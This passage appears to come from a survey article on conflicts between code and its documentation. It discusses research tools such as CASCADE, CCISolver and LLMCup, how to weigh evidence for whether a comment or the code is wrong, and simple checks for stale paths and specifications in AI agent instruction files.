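"Trust the code" is a reasonable default for style, because many lines of existing code show what the team does, but it is a poor general rule for repair, where some of the code is assumed to be wrong. If a comment correctly says that a sort ignores case, an agent that follows the case-sensitive code will keep the bug. Xu and Wu did not test their sentence on such cases, because they had made the file the outdated source in all 40 projects.

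As *DocPrism* (2025) puts it, a direct conflict between code and documentation implies that one of them is wrong. The conflict alone doesn't show which. (A comment that merely leaves out something the code does is incomplete, which is a different and more common problem.)

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which trusting the comment would have been a mistake. The Apache Commons Lang method `startsWithAny` checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. According to its comment, the method ignored case, so "HELLO World!" should have matched "hell", but the code required the case to match. The developers corrected one word in the comment. The comment was probably copied from a similar method, so it may never have been right for this one.

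A repair system that encountered this conflict before the developers did could look for three kinds of evidence. The entries in the table are hypothetical.

| Evidence | The comment is probably wrong if | The code is probably wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A test expects "HELLO World!" not to match "hell" | A test expects them to match |
| Change history | A commit made the method case-sensitive on purpose and left the comment alone | A tidying-up commit accidentally removed the step that ignored case |
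| Callers | Other code converts both texts to lowercase before it calls the method | Other code passes in whatever a user typed and needs a match |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A test only repeats what the code does if a developer or a model wrote it by running the code and recording the result, and it only repeats what the comment says if a model wrote it from the comment. The commit history doesn't help if the comment and the code arrived in the same commit. Callers are the best guide to what a change would break, but the developers of a public library can't see most of its callers.

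A bug report isn't always independent evidence that the code is wrong. A user who reads the comment, tries "hell" and gets no match may well report a bug, but that report shows only that the comment and the code disagree, which was already known. A report of a wrong result in the user's own program, such as a search that misses a customer's name, gives more reason to change the code.

The system should therefore check where each piece of evidence came from before counting how many pieces support each side. If a deliberate commit and the callers both show that the method should be case-sensitive, the system can leave the code unchanged and propose correcting the comment. If the evidence is evenly divided, it can ask the developer, as with any ambiguous document.

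#### Rules that describe the future

Sometimes documentation disagrees with the code because the developers plan to change the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which, and confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file.

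One of these rules banned imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because the developers were removing it. The code contained 132 such imports when they wrote the rule, so an agent that followed the code instead of the rule would have added more. The project's history supports the rule, since the number of imports had fallen to 74 by the end of the study.

A project's history doesn't always show whether a rule is stale. Another project banned direct use of the standard Go package `encoding/json` in its business code. That code imported the package in 107 places, and the number hadn't changed by the end of the study. The developers might have abandoned the rule or not yet started applying it, and someone would have to ask them to find out. They could have prevented the confusion by stating that the rule applied only to new code.

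### Finding conflicts by running code

CASCADE, the tool that Kiecker and colleagues built, looks for disagreements between a method and its documentation by running tests.

1. A language model lists the behaviours in the documentation and writes a test for each.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the original body.
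4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a conflict only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

CASCADE uses the new version to catch bad tests. If the model invents a requirement that isn't in the documentation, the test will probably fail on both versions, and CASCADE will ignore it. This check doesn't help when the model misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

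Running the code matters because the mismatch can be hard to see. In `startsWithAny`, the comparison happens several calls deeper in the library. When the researchers only asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the comment and the method were inconsistent, its answer was usually no.

CASCADE found 13 previously unknown conflicts between documentation and code in Java, C# and Rust projects, and developers have since fixed 10 of them. It doesn't determine whether the documentation or the code is wrong, so a repair system would still need evidence from tests, history and callers.

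### Updating comments after a code change

Other tools run when the code changes, so they can compare the old code, the new code and the old comment. CCISolver (Zhong, Huo et al., 2025) first uses a small trained model to decide whether the change has made the comment wrong. If so, a larger language model rewrites the comment. In a typical case, a method that used to take a `DBObject` now takes a `Document`, but its comment still mentions `DBObject`.

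On the researchers' test set, CCISolver flagged 89.3% of the wrong comments (recall), and 89.8% of the comments it flagged were wrong (precision). Two of the researchers judged 150 rewritten comments and accepted 65.3%. Together, these results suggest that CCISolver would find and properly correct a little under 60% of the comments that a code change makes wrong.

The precision would be much lower in everyday use. The published scores imply that about 48% of the comments in the test set were wrong and that CCISolver also flagged about 9% of the correct ones. Few code changes in a real project make a comment wrong. In Kiecker and colleagues' test set, which they designed to be more realistic, 71 of 885 pairs of code and documentation (8%) were inconsistent. At that rate, only about 45% of CCISolver's warnings would be right:

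(0.08 × 0.893) / (0.08 × 0.893 + 0.92 × 0.094) ≈ 0.45

Scores from before 2025 need even more caution. Zhong and colleagues read 600 comments that a widely used dataset labels as inconsistent and found that 45.7% of the labels were wrong. The dataset's makers had assumed that developers who edit a comment along with the code are correcting the comment, but many had only added a detail or fixed a typo.

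#### How close the new comments come

*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) rewrites outdated comments but does not detect them. GPT-4o writes four candidate comments from prompts with zero, one, three and five examples, and a separate ranking model picks one. The chosen comment matched the developers' own update in 38.3% of 8,125 cases, compared with 25.7% for HebCup and 17.7% for CUP, two older tools. Most of the gain came from GPT-4o itself, which scored 37.0% with the five-example prompt and no ranking.

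The average combines very different results. LLMCup matched 82.8% of the updates that changed a single word revealed by the code change, such as a renamed parameter. It matched 9.5% of those that changed several words the code change didn't indicate, and these made up nearly half of the test cases. In these cases, the developers were adding something they knew that the code didn't show, which is the information that makes a comment useful for repair.

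Exact matching also rejects good comments. In one case, a method that used to return a list of names now returned true or false. The developers deleted the outdated phrase without replacing it, while LLMCup correctly added that the method "returns true if successful". People who compared LLMCup's comments with the developers' rated LLMCup's slightly higher on average.

#### When the code change is the bug

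Both tools treat the code change as correct and the comment as out of date. Suppose a developer accidentally removes `key=str.lower` while tidying up a sorting method, and the comment still describes a sort that ignores case. A comment updater could flag the comment and rewrite it to describe a case-sensitive sort. The comment would then match the code, and the only written evidence of the bug would be gone. The new comment would have the same defect as one that a model generates from faulty code.

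A safer tool would show the developer the old comment next to the code change and ask which one is wrong. Answering takes a few seconds, while the developer still remembers the purpose of the change. If a tool rewrites the comment automatically anyway, the old version remains in the project's history, where a repair system can look for it.

### Updating API documentation

API documentation is further from the code than comments are, so a tool first has to find the passages that a code change affects. *Can LLMs Update API Documentation?* by Lee, Heo and Dearstyne does this in three steps.

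1. A program compares successive versions of the source code and records *change rules*, each of which states that a name has changed, disappeared or been added.
2. It splits the documentation into short passages and searches them for the old names. For an addition, it looks for new functions that have no entry although their neighbours do.
3. A language model gets the passage and the matching rule, and updates the passage with as few other changes as possible.

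In a Spring Boot manual, for example, the rule recorded that `MyDataSourcesConfiguration` had been renamed `MyAdditionalDataSourceConfiguration`, and the model replaced the name and left the surrounding text unchanged.

The researchers tested the last step on 57 real updates from five Java projects. They scored the references to code in each passage with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.921 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.900, while three other models scored between 0.697 and 0.797. The models handled changed and deleted names easily but were much less reliable on additions. Scores for additions ranged from 0 to 1 because the models often left out information or referred to the wrong code.

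These scores do not cover finding outdated passages, because the models received only passages that needed an update. When Lee and colleagues ran the whole process on current documentation and sent five suggestions to developers, the developers accepted two. Two others were false alarms, because the program could not read some files written for a different version of Java. The fifth removed the name of a deleted feature, but the developers wanted to know what had replaced it. Five suggestions are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate, but none of the three failures was due to the wording.

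### Warnings about paths and specifications

Stale paths are the easiest to catch, and checking project history makes the warnings more accurate. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, only 42% of the missing paths the researchers reviewed were real errors. Among those that existed when they were documented but later disappeared, 30 of 32 were real errors. A checker that reports only paths that have disappeared would miss those that were wrong from the start, but developers would have little reason to ignore its warnings.

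For prose that contains no checkable names, a tool can detect changes in the code that the prose describes. Vasilopoulos's game had 34 specification documents and a list of the source files each one covered. At the start of every session, a script checked recent commits and warned the agent if someone had changed a source file but not its specification. Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week, including a review every two weeks.

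Vasilopoulos reports no error rate for these warnings. They would also appear after changes that do not affect behaviour. More seriously, any edit to the specification in the same period would presumably suppress the warning, even if the outdated sentence remained. All three stale lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied had survived at least two later edits of their files.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several safeguards for agent programs but did not test them. A program could check the paths in an instruction file when it loads the file, and treat a test run with no tests as a failure. It could also turn on the shell's `pipefail` setting, which makes a chain of commands fail if any command fails. With that setting, `pytest tests/ifds | tail` would have counted as an error.

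Agents can also report stale text when asked. Without a request, they mentioned the stale path in 21 of the 133 runs in which they used one. When given Xu and Wu's sentence asking for a list of inconsistencies, they reported a conflict in all 160 runs. The comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different kinds of stale text, but the request is only one line long. Neither experiment tested whether agents would also correct the file when asked, or how often their corrections would be right.
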